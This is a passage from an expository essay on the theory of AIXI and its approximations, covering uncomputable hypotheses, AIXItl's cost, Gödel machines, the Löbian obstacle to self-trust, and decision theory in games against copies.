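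If halting oracles were added to the hypothesis class, the same problem would arise one level up. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later post by Dai, generalizes the argument. Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Such a language, however powerful, therefore cannot describe a box that correctly reports whether any given sentence of the language is true, and a prior based on the language's descriptions gives the box no weight. Yet we can describe the box in English, and we would give its existence a small but nonzero probability. Dai takes this to suggest that no formal prior can capture everything we mean by induction.

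He also has a version based on Berry's paradox, the puzzle about "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words". For any prior P, there is a first string to which P gives a probability below 2^(−1,000,000). If P is easy to describe, this description of the string is short, so a perfect form of Occam's razor should give the string a fairly high probability, which P by construction does not.

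When Dai (2009) raised the matter again in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's prior does not have to assume that the universe is computable. He said it is meant to do as well as any computable way of forming expectations, including the expectations of people who believe in uncomputable things. A theorem supports him. A predictor loses one bit when it gives probability 1/2 to what happens, and two bits when it gives 1/4. If a scientist's prediction method is computable and has a weight of 2^(−1000) in the mixture, then the mixture's total loss exceeds the scientist's by at most 1,000 bits on every sequence of observations, whatever produced it.

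So if the scientist learns to predict something about the box, Solomonoff's predictor will soon do about as well. A LessWrong post, *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*, makes this point by describing the hypotheses as maps, not territories. The predictor can use the box's answers once it has seen them, and nobody can systematically work out the uncomputable ones in advance. On the original mailing list, a member who signed himself Ben argued that such paradoxes never arise in the experience of any finite system. For example, after a year of hourly questions, the box has given 8,760 answers, and a program containing those answers fits them perfectly.

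Another commenter questioned the set-up, suggesting in a reply to *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that the agent should be unable to conceive of a truth-telling box, rather than merely giving it a probability of zero. If the agent's language cannot define truth, the agent cannot state the hypothesis it is supposed to be wrongly rejecting. The agent then no longer appears to hold a mistaken belief, but the commenter still accepts Dai's point that we can entertain an idea that the agent cannot.

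Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for a predictor but less so for AIXI, which would have to decide whether to buy a second box. The bound on losses covers only the observations AIXI receives, so it does not ensure that AIXI correctly values a purchase it has never made. An agent that undervalues the box may never buy one and so may never discover its mistake.

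## Can AIXI take the cost of its own computation into account?

AIXI might undervalue a box that solves the halting problem, but it gives no value to a faster processor for its own thinking. The environment does not change while AIXI chooses an action, however long the choice takes. AIXI also plans on the assumption that it will choose perfectly in every later cycle, and a faster processor cannot improve perfect choices. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as a general feature of traditional models of rational action, in which a dualistic agent never has to reason about its own internal parts.

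If a robot runs an approximation of AIXI that takes three seconds to plan each movement, and someone throws it a ball that will land in one second, the ball will be on the floor by the time the robot moves. The robot could learn that balls are always on the floor when it moves, and even that they are still in the air after someone installs a certain chip in it, because a program can describe that pattern. But no program in its prior can describe the chip as speeding up the robot's own planning. The robot also can't decide to think less, because it selects an action only at the end of a calculation, and "stop calculating now" is not one of the options.

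AIXI is also never uncertain about the result of a calculation it knows how to do. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can read the message, but for a large key an ordinary computer would take impractically long to find them. The program that searches for them is short, however, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, and from then on it can read every such message immediately.

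Hutter considers this separation of data efficiency from computation time one of the key insights behind the theory. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that discussions of intelligence often overlook the work involved. An output can have a short description and still have great computational depth, which is the least work needed to produce it from a description of nearly minimal length. In Sunehag's sense, a system knows how to solve a problem only if it can produce a solution within a given work budget. AIXI has no limit on its computation, so it "knows" the decrypted message in a sense that no physical machine can.

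### How AIXItl works

Hutter designed AIXItl as a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. He first considered limiting the length and running time of the environment programs in the prior and then planning as AIXI does. But the resulting agent is guaranteed to outperform only agents that also search through every possible future. A chess player that searches this way in a reasonable time plays very badly.

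AIXItl instead searches through policies, which may use any shortcut and may keep notes from earlier cycles. In each cycle k, a policy program p prints an action and a number w, its claim about the total reward it would collect from then on. Programs that exaggerate would win every comparison, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never do. After every possible history, the claim must satisfy

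$$w_k^p \;\le\; V_k^{p\xi}$$

where V is the reward that AIXI's prior ξ leads one to expect from following p. A program can approximate V from below, so one can always write a valid program by stopping the approximation early and claiming the value reached so far.

The designer of AIXItl chooses three limits: a maximum policy length l, a maximum time t for each decision a policy makes, and a maximum proof length, which Hutter writes as l_P.

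1. Go through every string of l_P bits and keep those that prove, in a fixed logical system, that some program never exaggerates.
2. Discard any of these programs that is longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it has not answered after t steps, stop it and count its claim for that cycle as 0.
4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 4.

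There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes roughly t·2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and t is a million, that is about 10^36 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need around 40 billion years to choose one action.

The proof search happens only once, before the first action, but it usually takes even more computation. It takes on the order of l_P²·2^(l_P) steps, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10^307 steps.

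### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the length and time limits that has a short enough proof of validity. This means that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that program's after every history. The theorem follows almost immediately from the construction, because AIXItl always adopts the highest claim.

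The comparison gives AIXItl far more time than its rivals, which have only t steps per cycle, so it does not show that AIXItl makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Hutter would have preferred an agent that matches every rival within the same time limit, but he doubts one exists.

The theorem also compares claims, which can differ from rewards. In the earlier Left/Right example with three steps to go, pressing Right first and then whichever action gives more reward yields 3.4 on average, while always pressing Left yields 3. Suppose only two programs have passed the proof test. One follows the better policy and claims 3.4 in the first cycle but 0 in every later cycle, which is valid because claims may be too low. The other always presses Left and claims exactly the reward it will get. AIXItl presses Right in the first cycle, then switches programs and presses Left twice, even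 if Right has just given a reward of 3. Its average total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, less than either program would get alone.

Hutter also acknowledges that a program may choose good actions but take too long to justify them with a high claim, or may be valid but have no proof of validity within the length limit. Programs must also be able to continue strategies that other programs began, and he notes that it is hard to take over someone else's chess game halfway through. He expects AIXItl's behavior to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that some versions of AIXI are not limit computable, so his expectation cannot hold for every version.

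AIXItl's designer fixes limits on its computation, but AIXItl doesn't weigh the cost of that computation. The value V still comes from a prior in which thinking takes no time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* points out that AIXItl measures time in cycles of input and output. Its model would be the same however much time passed in the outside world between a percept and the next action.

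### The Monte Carlo approximation

MC-AIXI-CTW, the game-playing program mentioned earlier, is a more practical approximation that Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues developed around 2010. Its hypotheses are models that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. It averages over a huge number of these models efficiently, using a data-compression method called context-tree weighting. To plan, it samples possible futures at random (the "Monte Carlo" part) and concentrates on the more promising actions. Hutter reports that the same program learned all its games, from tic-tac-toe to Pac-Man, by trial and error.

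MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI, drops the proof search used in AIXItl. It also drops AIXI's universal hypothesis class, so it cannot learn a pattern that depends on events too far in the past. It still cannot reason about its own computation. The programmers chose how many futures it sampled before each move, and the games paused until it finished.

### An agent whose clock keeps running

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that does take into account the resources its own computation uses. Its hardware performs one elementary operation per time step, and the environment can change at every step. The agent divides its time between a program that acts, which can initially be any learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, the agent's initial code,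 what its designers assume about the environment, and a utility function.

The searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) \;>\; u(\text{keep the old code and go on searching})$$

where u is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. When it finds one, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The right side already includes the value of any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that switching is better than waiting for an alternative, provided that the axioms are consistent.

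This machine can have a reason to build faster hardware. Schmidhuber imagines one with a lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend the first ten building a better computer. If its reward were proportional to the amount of computing it did, and it received none during those ten years, it would still end up with more reward overall if the new computer were more than about 11% faster. The machine can also decide to think less. If the fridge is empty at 8:00 and the shops close at 8:30, it may be able to prove that it should leave now and work out the route details later.

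Schmidhuber also suggests using AIXItl as the program that initially chooses a Gödel machine's actions. Suppose that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest possible reward. AIXItl would earn nothing until its proof search was over. The Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should abandon AIXItl's search and start pressing the lever.

AIXItl cannot do this for itself, because its proof search and selection rule are fixed code. It can switch policies in every cycle, but it never evaluates other ways of choosing among them. The commenter on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* proposes connecting AIXItl to a robot that AIXItl's actions can reprogram, with a backup that restores AIXItl after each new program has run. AIXItl would then model the robot as an external device, not as one that also runs AIXItl.

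### Why a proof-based agent may not trust its successor

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about formal proof systems, and AIXI doesn't use one. It adds up the weights of programs and compares totals. Hutter uses this point against John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that Gödel's results show the human mind is not a computer. He thinks they wrongly assume that a mind, human or mechanical, is an infallible deductive machine.

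AIXItl and the Gödel machine rely on proofs. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so AIXItl must reject some valid policies and a Gödel machine must pass up some real improvements. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, since humans can do little about unprovable improvements either.

An agent faces a harder problem when it has to reason about its own future proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it using a simple agent that has a safe default action. The agent takes another action only if it has a proof, in some theory T, that the action is at least as good as the default.

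Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The successor will take either its default or an action that T proves to be at least as good. The agent would like to conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its default, but for that it needs the following principle to hold within T:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi$$

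where φ can be any statement about how good an action is. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves this principle for a particular φ, then T also proves φ itself. So if T had the principle for "every action is at least as good as the default", it would prove that statement whether or not it was true. For φ = "0 = 1", the principle amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot justify building even an exact copy of itself, at least by this route.

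Simply adding the principle as an axiom leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point but does not care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

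One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. An agent that starts with a theory T₇, which trusts T₆, which trusts T₅, and so on down to T₀, can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also report an infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next for a restricted class of statements, such as "the AI never destroys the world" in a computable environment. An agent that uses this sequence can rewrite itself indefinitely.

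They argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle too. A Gödel machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory will be reliable. It also cannot prove that switching to new code is strictly better than keeping its old code, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the old code might happen to find a proof that leads it to the best possible policy.

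Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it assumes consistency and applies only to rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But many useful rewrites may have no such proof. The lever example avoids this problem because nothing could earn more than the maximum reward at every step, so the machine can compare the two options without relying on anything the old code might prove.

Limiting an agent's resources does not remove Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of it for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Reasoning with probabilities may be more promising. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, and credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not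 block such agents. But probabilities alone are not enough. Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier probabilistic system that runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

AIXI and AIXItl, as Hutter defines them, avoid the obstacle to trusting a modified self only because neither can consider modifying itself. AIXI's definition assumes that it will maximize expected reward in every future cycle. AIXItl finishes its proofs before it starts acting and never evaluates a successor.

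### Incoherent or incomplete?

In *Reductio ad Absurdum*, Thorisson (2013) argues that one cannot judge intelligence apart from the medium that computes, because every medium needs time and energy. *The Problem with AIXI*, a LessWrong post, similarly treats AIXI's lack of self-improvement as a sign that its model of the agent is mistaken rather than merely idealized.

An ideal that ignores computation can be a poor guide to what an agent should do. Suppose an exact method takes ten seconds per decision and earns 10 points each time, while a rule of thumb takes one second and earns 9. Over 100 seconds, the exact method earns 100 points and the rule of thumb earns 900. Interrupting the exact method after one second doesn't help, because it has no answer yet. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* suggests more generally that designs that would be perfectly rational with enough time may be poor starting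 points for agents that don't have it, though it describes this as an unproven belief.

None of this makes AIXI's definition contradictory. AIXI assumes that computation uses no resources, which is false of real machines, much as a physics problem may assume there is no friction. Its theorems still follow from that assumption, including the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score. But AIXI cannot provide a ranking of agents that share the same limited hardware.

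The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximize expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. This is hard to make precise. Under a literal reading, the best option is usually to pick the right action without deliberating, which an agent could do only by luck. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by evaluating whole programs. The best program is the one with the highest average utility when run on a given machine in a given class of environments, including the effects of the time it spends computing.

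One could define a bounded AIXI by using the universal prior to average each program's performance over environments that keep changing while the agent computes. There are finitely many programs of at most l bits, so one of them must have the highest average. The definition would be consistent, but the best program would depend on the hardware as well as on the reference machine. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and let the environment compute the agent. Sunehag instead compares systems across a range of work budgets, so that one is clearly better only if it can match anything the other achieves without doing more work than the other.

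A broader definition can therefore include the time that computation takes, which AIXI's definition omits. Uncertainty about calculations is harder to add. Standard probability theory requires an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including whether a particular 500-digit number is prime. But a person who has not done the calculation can reasonably be unsure. This problem is called logical uncertainty, and *Embedded World-Models*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes it among the difficulties facing an agent that is part of its world. To decide whether a calculation is worth doing, an agent needs some estimate of the answer beforehand, and AIXI's definition has no place for such an estimate.

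## Can AIXI's hypotheses include a world that contains AIXI?

AIXI cannot estimate the result of its own calculation in advance. Its hypotheses do not help, because in general none of them can describe a world in which a second AIXI is making the same calculation. The argument has four steps.

1. AIXI gives weight only to lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.
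2. No program can compute AIXI's choices.
3. An environment that shows AIXI the moves of a second AIXI is therefore not lower semicomputable. Each possible move has a probability of either 0 or 1. If a program could approximate these probabilities from below, we could wait until one of them passed 1/2 and then know the move, so we could compute AIXI.
4. This environment has a prior weight of zero. The convergence theorem for universal prediction assumes that the true environment has positive weight, so it guarantees nothing here.

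The same argument rules out a program that describes the whole world, including AIXI, because that program would have to compute AIXI's actions instead of receiving them as input.

The third step has exceptions. A short program could stand in for AIXI with environment C in its prior, because that agent pressed Left at every step. The step also fails if AIXI has a fixed lifetime, because its policy is then a finite table and some program contains it. If two players each show one side of a coin in each of ten rounds, a table of one player's moves needs 349,525 entries, one for each history that could precede a move. The earlier bound of about 1.4 mistakes per bit allows more than 480,000 mistakes for a program that spells out this table at one bit per entry, so it places no useful limit on mistakes in a ten-round game.

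### Two players who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The Matcher wins if the coins match, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic and each predicts the other perfectly. If the Matcher is going to show heads, the Mismatcher foresees this and shows tails. But the Matcher foresees that too, so it shows tails, and the Mismatcher should have shown heads.

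No pair of moves ends this regress. Every round has a loser who would have won by showing the other side, so the loser must have predicted wrongly or failed to act on its prediction. Human players can avoid this problem by tossing their coins, which makes each side equally likely, but AIXI never randomizes. If heads and tails look equally good, it picks the first in dictionary order, and an opponent that knew this rule would win every time.

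Leike and Hutter show that AIXI learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes. A Matcher that keeps losing with heads will learn that heads loses. It may also believe that tails would have lost, perhaps because its opponent sees its coin first, and nothing it observes contradicts this. We therefore cannot prove that two AIXIs are outside each other's hypothesis classes by arguing that each would otherwise learn its true environment and eventually predict the other's coin, which is impossible.

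A more careful argument does work. Suppose each agent plans one round ahead and gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let w be the probability that one of them currently gives to its true environment. In any round it is about to lose, the other side of the coin would win in the true environment, so its expected reward for that side is at least w. It prefers the side it actually shows, so its expected reward for that side is at least w as well. It therefore gives the coming loss a probability of at most 1 − w. The true environment predicted the loss with certainty, so Bayes' rule raises its probability from w to at least w/(1 − w). Taking reciprocals gives

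$$\frac{1}{w_{\text{new}}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w}-1$$

Each loss lowers 1/w by at least 1, and a win never raises it. Since w cannot exceed 1, an agent that starts with w = w₀ can lose at most 1/w₀ − 1 times. If w₀ is 1/1,024 for both agents, they can lose at most 2,046 times combined. Every round has a loser, so a 2,047th round would contradict this limit. So in an endless game, at least one of the two agents must give the other zero weight.

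This argument does not depend on computability, so it holds for any prior, and adding more environments to AIXI's class cannot solve the problem. Putnam's diagonal argument shows why. If a class contains the opposite of every strategy in it, then each deterministic predictor in the class has an opponent, also in the class, that always shows the side the predictor does not expect. The predictor never learns to predict this opponent, so a predictor that can learn everything in the class must be outside it. If we add that predictor and its opposite to the class, we need a still stronger predictor.

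### The grain of truth in game theory

Game theorists met the same difficulty when they asked whether rational players who start with different beliefs will learn to play well against each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a positive answer in 1993 for games that repeat forever. Each player has a prior over the other players' strategies and always makes the best response to its current beliefs. The result requires a "grain of truth", which means that each prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. The players then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

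The condition is harder to satisfy than it looks because the other players are also making best responses, so a suitable class of strategies has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, the players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

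In one class of strategies, a player cooperates until round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class has one such strategy for each t, plus one that never defects first. The best response to an opponent who will start defecting in round 10 is to start in round 9, which is also in the class. A player who is unsure of the opponent's t should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect in the next round, and then defect forever. This strategy is in the class whatever the player's prior, so the class has a grain of truth. Two such players will either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

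Leike and colleagues point out that adding just tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, destroys the grain of truth. No strategy in the original class forgives a defection, so it is pointless to start cooperating again after one. Tit-for-tat does forgive, so a player who thinks the opponent might be using it may defect and then go back to cooperating to see what happens. No strategy in the enlarged class does this.

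Until 2016, small examples of this kind were the only classes known to have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues cite results by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young showing that no class with a grain of truth can have certain properties all at once. In 2009, Hutter listed finding a large class as an open question. Leike and colleagues found one by giving the agents a reflective oracle, which may answer some questions at random.

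A Bayesian agent that must also learn the rules of the game can get stuck following a poor policy, as AIXI did with environment C, even if its prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment a positive probability.

### Yudkowsky's prisoner's dilemma

In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky claimed that people can easily solve some problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle. He meant a fair test that someone could physically set up and that scored agents only by their reward. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not believe him. Shane Legg, who later wrote *Universal Intelligence* with Hutter, guessed that the test would ask AIXI to judge statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable in a given system. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would do well at this, because its rewards would teach it to judge the statements as the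 questioner did.

Yudkowsky objected that AIXI cannot take account of the correlation between its own decisions and those of similar agents, as in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In a message to another list that May, *Re: Status of Superrationality* (2003), he stated the principle behind the objection, which he called the Golden Law. He argued that because identical decision processes return identical outputs wherever they run, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of every copy of its decision process, not just its own body.

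Two identical programs in identical situations will make the same move, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. An agent that understands this will cooperate. Suppose AIXI instead assumes that its copy cooperates with probability p, regardless of its own move. The expected reward is then 3p for cooperating and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so both AIXIs defect and get 1 each.

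This calculation leaves out part of AIXI's hypothesis class. In each cycle, a hypothesis reads AIXI's action before it prints a percept, so one very short program describes an opponent that simply copies AIXI's current move. This "mirror" program is wrong about how the copy works, since the copy never sees the move. Its predictions are nevertheless right in every round. If AIXI gives the mirror program a probability of q, cooperating is better whenever

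$$3q+(1-q)\,3p\;>\;q+(1-q)(3p+1)$$

which simplifies to q > 1/3. So in a single round AIXI may cooperate or defect, depending on its prior.

If the game repeats, AIXI can test the mirror program. Suppose AIXI gives it probability 0.2 and gives 0.8 to the only other program that fits the history, in which the opponent always defects. Defecting gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Cooperating gives 3 under the mirror program and 0 under the other. These are the payoffs of the earlier choice between Left and Right, with "defect" for Left and "cooperate" for Right. As in that example, AIXI defects with one round left but tries cooperating with three rounds left. Its copy has the same prior and the same history, so it tries cooperating at the same moment. Each gets 3, which rules out the "always defects" program, and they cooperate to the end.

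A far-sighted AIXI can therefore do well against an exact copy in a perfectly symmetrical game, even though the true environment has no weight in its prior. But if the two agents stand in different places and see different camera images, their calculations may no longer give the same result. The mirror program will then make mistakes, and AIXI has no accurate hypothesis to replace it.

People also disagree about whether AIXI makes a mistake by defecting in a single round. Hal Finney, whose message Yudkowsky was answering that May, said that most game theorists consider cooperation irrational even when it leads to a higher payoff. On this view, an agent should count only what its choice causes, and its choice does not cause its copy to do anything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, attributes this view to classical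 game theory but rejects it, arguing that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, develops another alternative, in which a decision is the output of an abstract computation that several physical systems may carry out. If either alternative is right, AIXI follows the wrong theory of choice. That would be a serious fault in an ideal of rationality, but AIXI would still be consistent, and the orthodox theory would still recommend defecting.

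### Copies that a computer could run

The contradiction in these arguments comes from assuming that each agent has the other in its hypothesis class, not from the definition of AIXI alone. Each AIXI is a function from histories to actions, so connecting a Matcher to a Mismatcher produces one sequence of coins, which at least one of them predicts badly. The arguments do show that the theorems about AIXI do not cover a world with other AIXIs in it.

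Hutter assumes that the relevant parts of the real world are computable, which suggests a defence. If he is right, nobody will ever build a second AIXI, and every agent AIXI could meet would be computable and therefore in its hypothesis class. An ideal AIXI surrounded by AIXItl robots would learn to predict them, so its inability to represent itself would do no harm.

This defence works for AIXI as mathematics, but it offers little to anyone who wants to use AIXI as a guide for building machines. Nobody will build the ideal AIXI, and a real approximation will meet other approximations with about the same resources, so the same regress returns within those limits. Suppose an agent averages over all environment programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Running about 2^l programs takes it about t·2^l steps, so a copy of it is too slow to be in the class it averages over.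 If l is 20 and t is a million, the agent takes about 10^12 steps. Raising t to 10^12 brings the old agent into the class, but the new agent takes about 10^18 steps.

AIXItl has a slightly different version of this problem. It evaluates policies using the full universal prior, so it gives weight to an environment that contains a copy of itself. But each policy it considers has only t steps per cycle, while AIXItl itself takes about t·2^l by Hutter's estimate, so no policy it can choose has time to simulate the copy. MC-AIXI-CTW, the game-playing program, considers only models with limited memory, which excludes a copy that learns from its whole history.

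Practical learning algorithms also tend to leave out agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues discuss recent methods that estimate how an agent's actions will influence what other agents learn. These methods often implicitly assume that the other agents are not making similar estimates.

Being computable can also create a new problem, which the LessWrong post *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes. It imagines an approximation of AIXI running on a physical computer inside an indestructible box. The computer obeys the laws of physics, so a program that simulated those laws closely enough would predict the computer's outputs along with everything else. The program would not need the agent's action as an input. It would make the same predictions whichever action the agent considered, so every action would have the same expected reward under that program. The post argues that the agent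 is likely to adopt such a world model, doubt that its decisions affect anything, and begin to behave erratically.

That outcome is not inevitable. If 99.9% of the weight is on programs that ignore the action, the other 0.1% determines what the agent does, and its behavior could still be sensible if those remaining programs are sensible. The resource limits also exclude an exact simulation of the agent, though perhaps not a rough one that predicts nearly as well. But the example shows that including the agent in its own hypothesis class is not enough, because a hypothesis's predictions must also depend on the agent's action.

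How much the regress harms a real machine depends on the task. A machine can often manage with a rough model of its rivals, as people do. In matching pennies, two equally matched approximations that fail to predict each other would each win about half the time, which is no worse than tossing a coin. The harm can be greater in the prisoner's dilemma, where failing to recognize a similar agent can lower both players' scores by 2 points in every round.

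Computable agents can sometimes avoid this loss without simulating each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that can read each other's source code before playing a single round. One of their programs cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two such programs meet, and let φ be the statement that both will cooperate. If φ has a proof, each program will find a proof that its opponent cooperates, so both will cooperate and φ will be true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ, so both programs cooperate.

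Löb's theorem, which stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successor, therefore also lets two such agents cooperate, and Critch's bounded version extends this result to programs with limited resources. The programs need not be identical. If its proof system is sound, such a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects. AIXI's approximations cannot simply adopt this method, because they cannot read their opponent's code. They would have to infer the code from the opponent's behavior, which again requires a hypothesis class that contains agents like themselves.

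## What happens if AIXI also predicts its own actions?

AIXI's hypotheses describe only the environment and take the agent's actions as inputs. The simplest fix is to treat the whole history as one sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and use Solomonoff's universal prior M to predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) recalls that when he first had this idea, he thought he had solved the problem. Other researchers have mostly taken it for granted that the fix fails. Wyeth and Hutter looked for a solid proof of this and found none, so they worked out what they could prove themselves.

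Joint AIXI plans ahead by expectimax, as AIXI does, but it calculates the probability of a percept differently. After history h and action a, the probability of percept e is

$$M(e\mid ha)=\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{M(ha)}$$

Each ν is a hypothesis about the whole sequence, so it assigns a probability to the agent's action as well as to the percept. When the agent considers an action, the hypotheses that gave it a high probability gain weight. M gives every finite history a positive probability, so the formula never divides by zero.

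In the earlier Left/Right example, Left gives 1 in both environments, and Right gives 0 in A and 3 in B. Suppose A also assigns probability 0.9 to the agent pressing Left, and B assigns probability 0.9 to it pressing Right.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering an action | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Given Left | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Given Right | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.08 |

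With one step left, AIXI values Right at 0.6 and presses Left. Joint AIXI values Right at 2.08 and presses it, because it treats its own choice of Right as evidence that it is in B.

This effect disappears if the prior assumes that the agent and the environment are independent. Each hypothesis then pairs a policy program with an environment program, and an action changes only the weights of the policy programs. Wyeth and Hutter show that such a prior gives AIXI's usual mixture, up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI's prior also contains hypotheses in which a common cause affects the actions and the percepts.

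### Actions as evidence

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so considering an action does not change the agent's beliefs about anything the action cannot affect. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) expresses the difference using a hidden state s that may influence both the action a and the outcome. Evidential decision theory weights the possible states by P(s | a), and causal decision theory weights them by P(s).

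The first of two standard examples is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory assigns an expected value of $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking both. Under causal decision theory, taking both is always better by $1,000, because the contents are already fixed. The two theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

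In the other example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but it is evidence of infection, so evidential decision theory recommends against it. Refusing does not cure anyone, so causal decision theory recommends petting the kitten.

Joint AIXI follows a version of evidential decision theory in which the agent updates on the action it is considering, but not on the actions it intends to take later. Everitt and colleagues also define an agent that updates on its whole future policy. Unlike joint AIXI, that agent would use its plan for tomorrow to predict today's percept if the percept depended on a prediction of tomorrow's choice.

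Treating actions as evidence could help an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. AIXI may cooperate because it models the copy with an inaccurate program that mirrors AIXI's move, but joint AIXI can use a hypothesis in which one process produces both moves.

The same feature can distort decisions about unusual actions. Suppose an agent has pressed Left a thousand times, and an ordinary hypothesis with nearly all the weight now gives Right a probability of one in a million. A strange hypothesis with a weight of one in ten thousand predicts that the agent will press Right at this step and then receive nothing. When the agent conditions on pressing Right, the strange hypothesis gets about 99% of the weight, so it almost entirely determines the value the agent assigns to Right. For a related agent, Wyeth lists as an open problem what happens when learning makes some actions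 extremely improbable.

### An echo that the predictor may not learn

Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires the whole sequence to come from a source in M's hypothesis class. Joint AIXI's actions need not come from such a source, for much the same reason that AIXI is outside its own class. But the agent only needs to predict the percepts well, since it chooses its actions, and the percepts may follow a simple rule once the actions are known.

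The mathematical question is therefore whether M can learn a rule that governs some bits of a sequence when the other bits are arbitrary. Hutter had posed this as an open problem, and Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied it in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) with a different application in mind. A program that learns to read handwriting sees an image, then its label, then another image. The label depends on the image in a fairly simple way, but there may be no computable rule for which image comes next.

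Their test case is a sequence ω in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. A child would soon notice the pattern. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some such sequence

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}M(\omega_{2n}\mid\omega_{<2n})<1$$

so there are infinitely many even positions at which M's probability for the correct bit stays below some fixed number less than 1.

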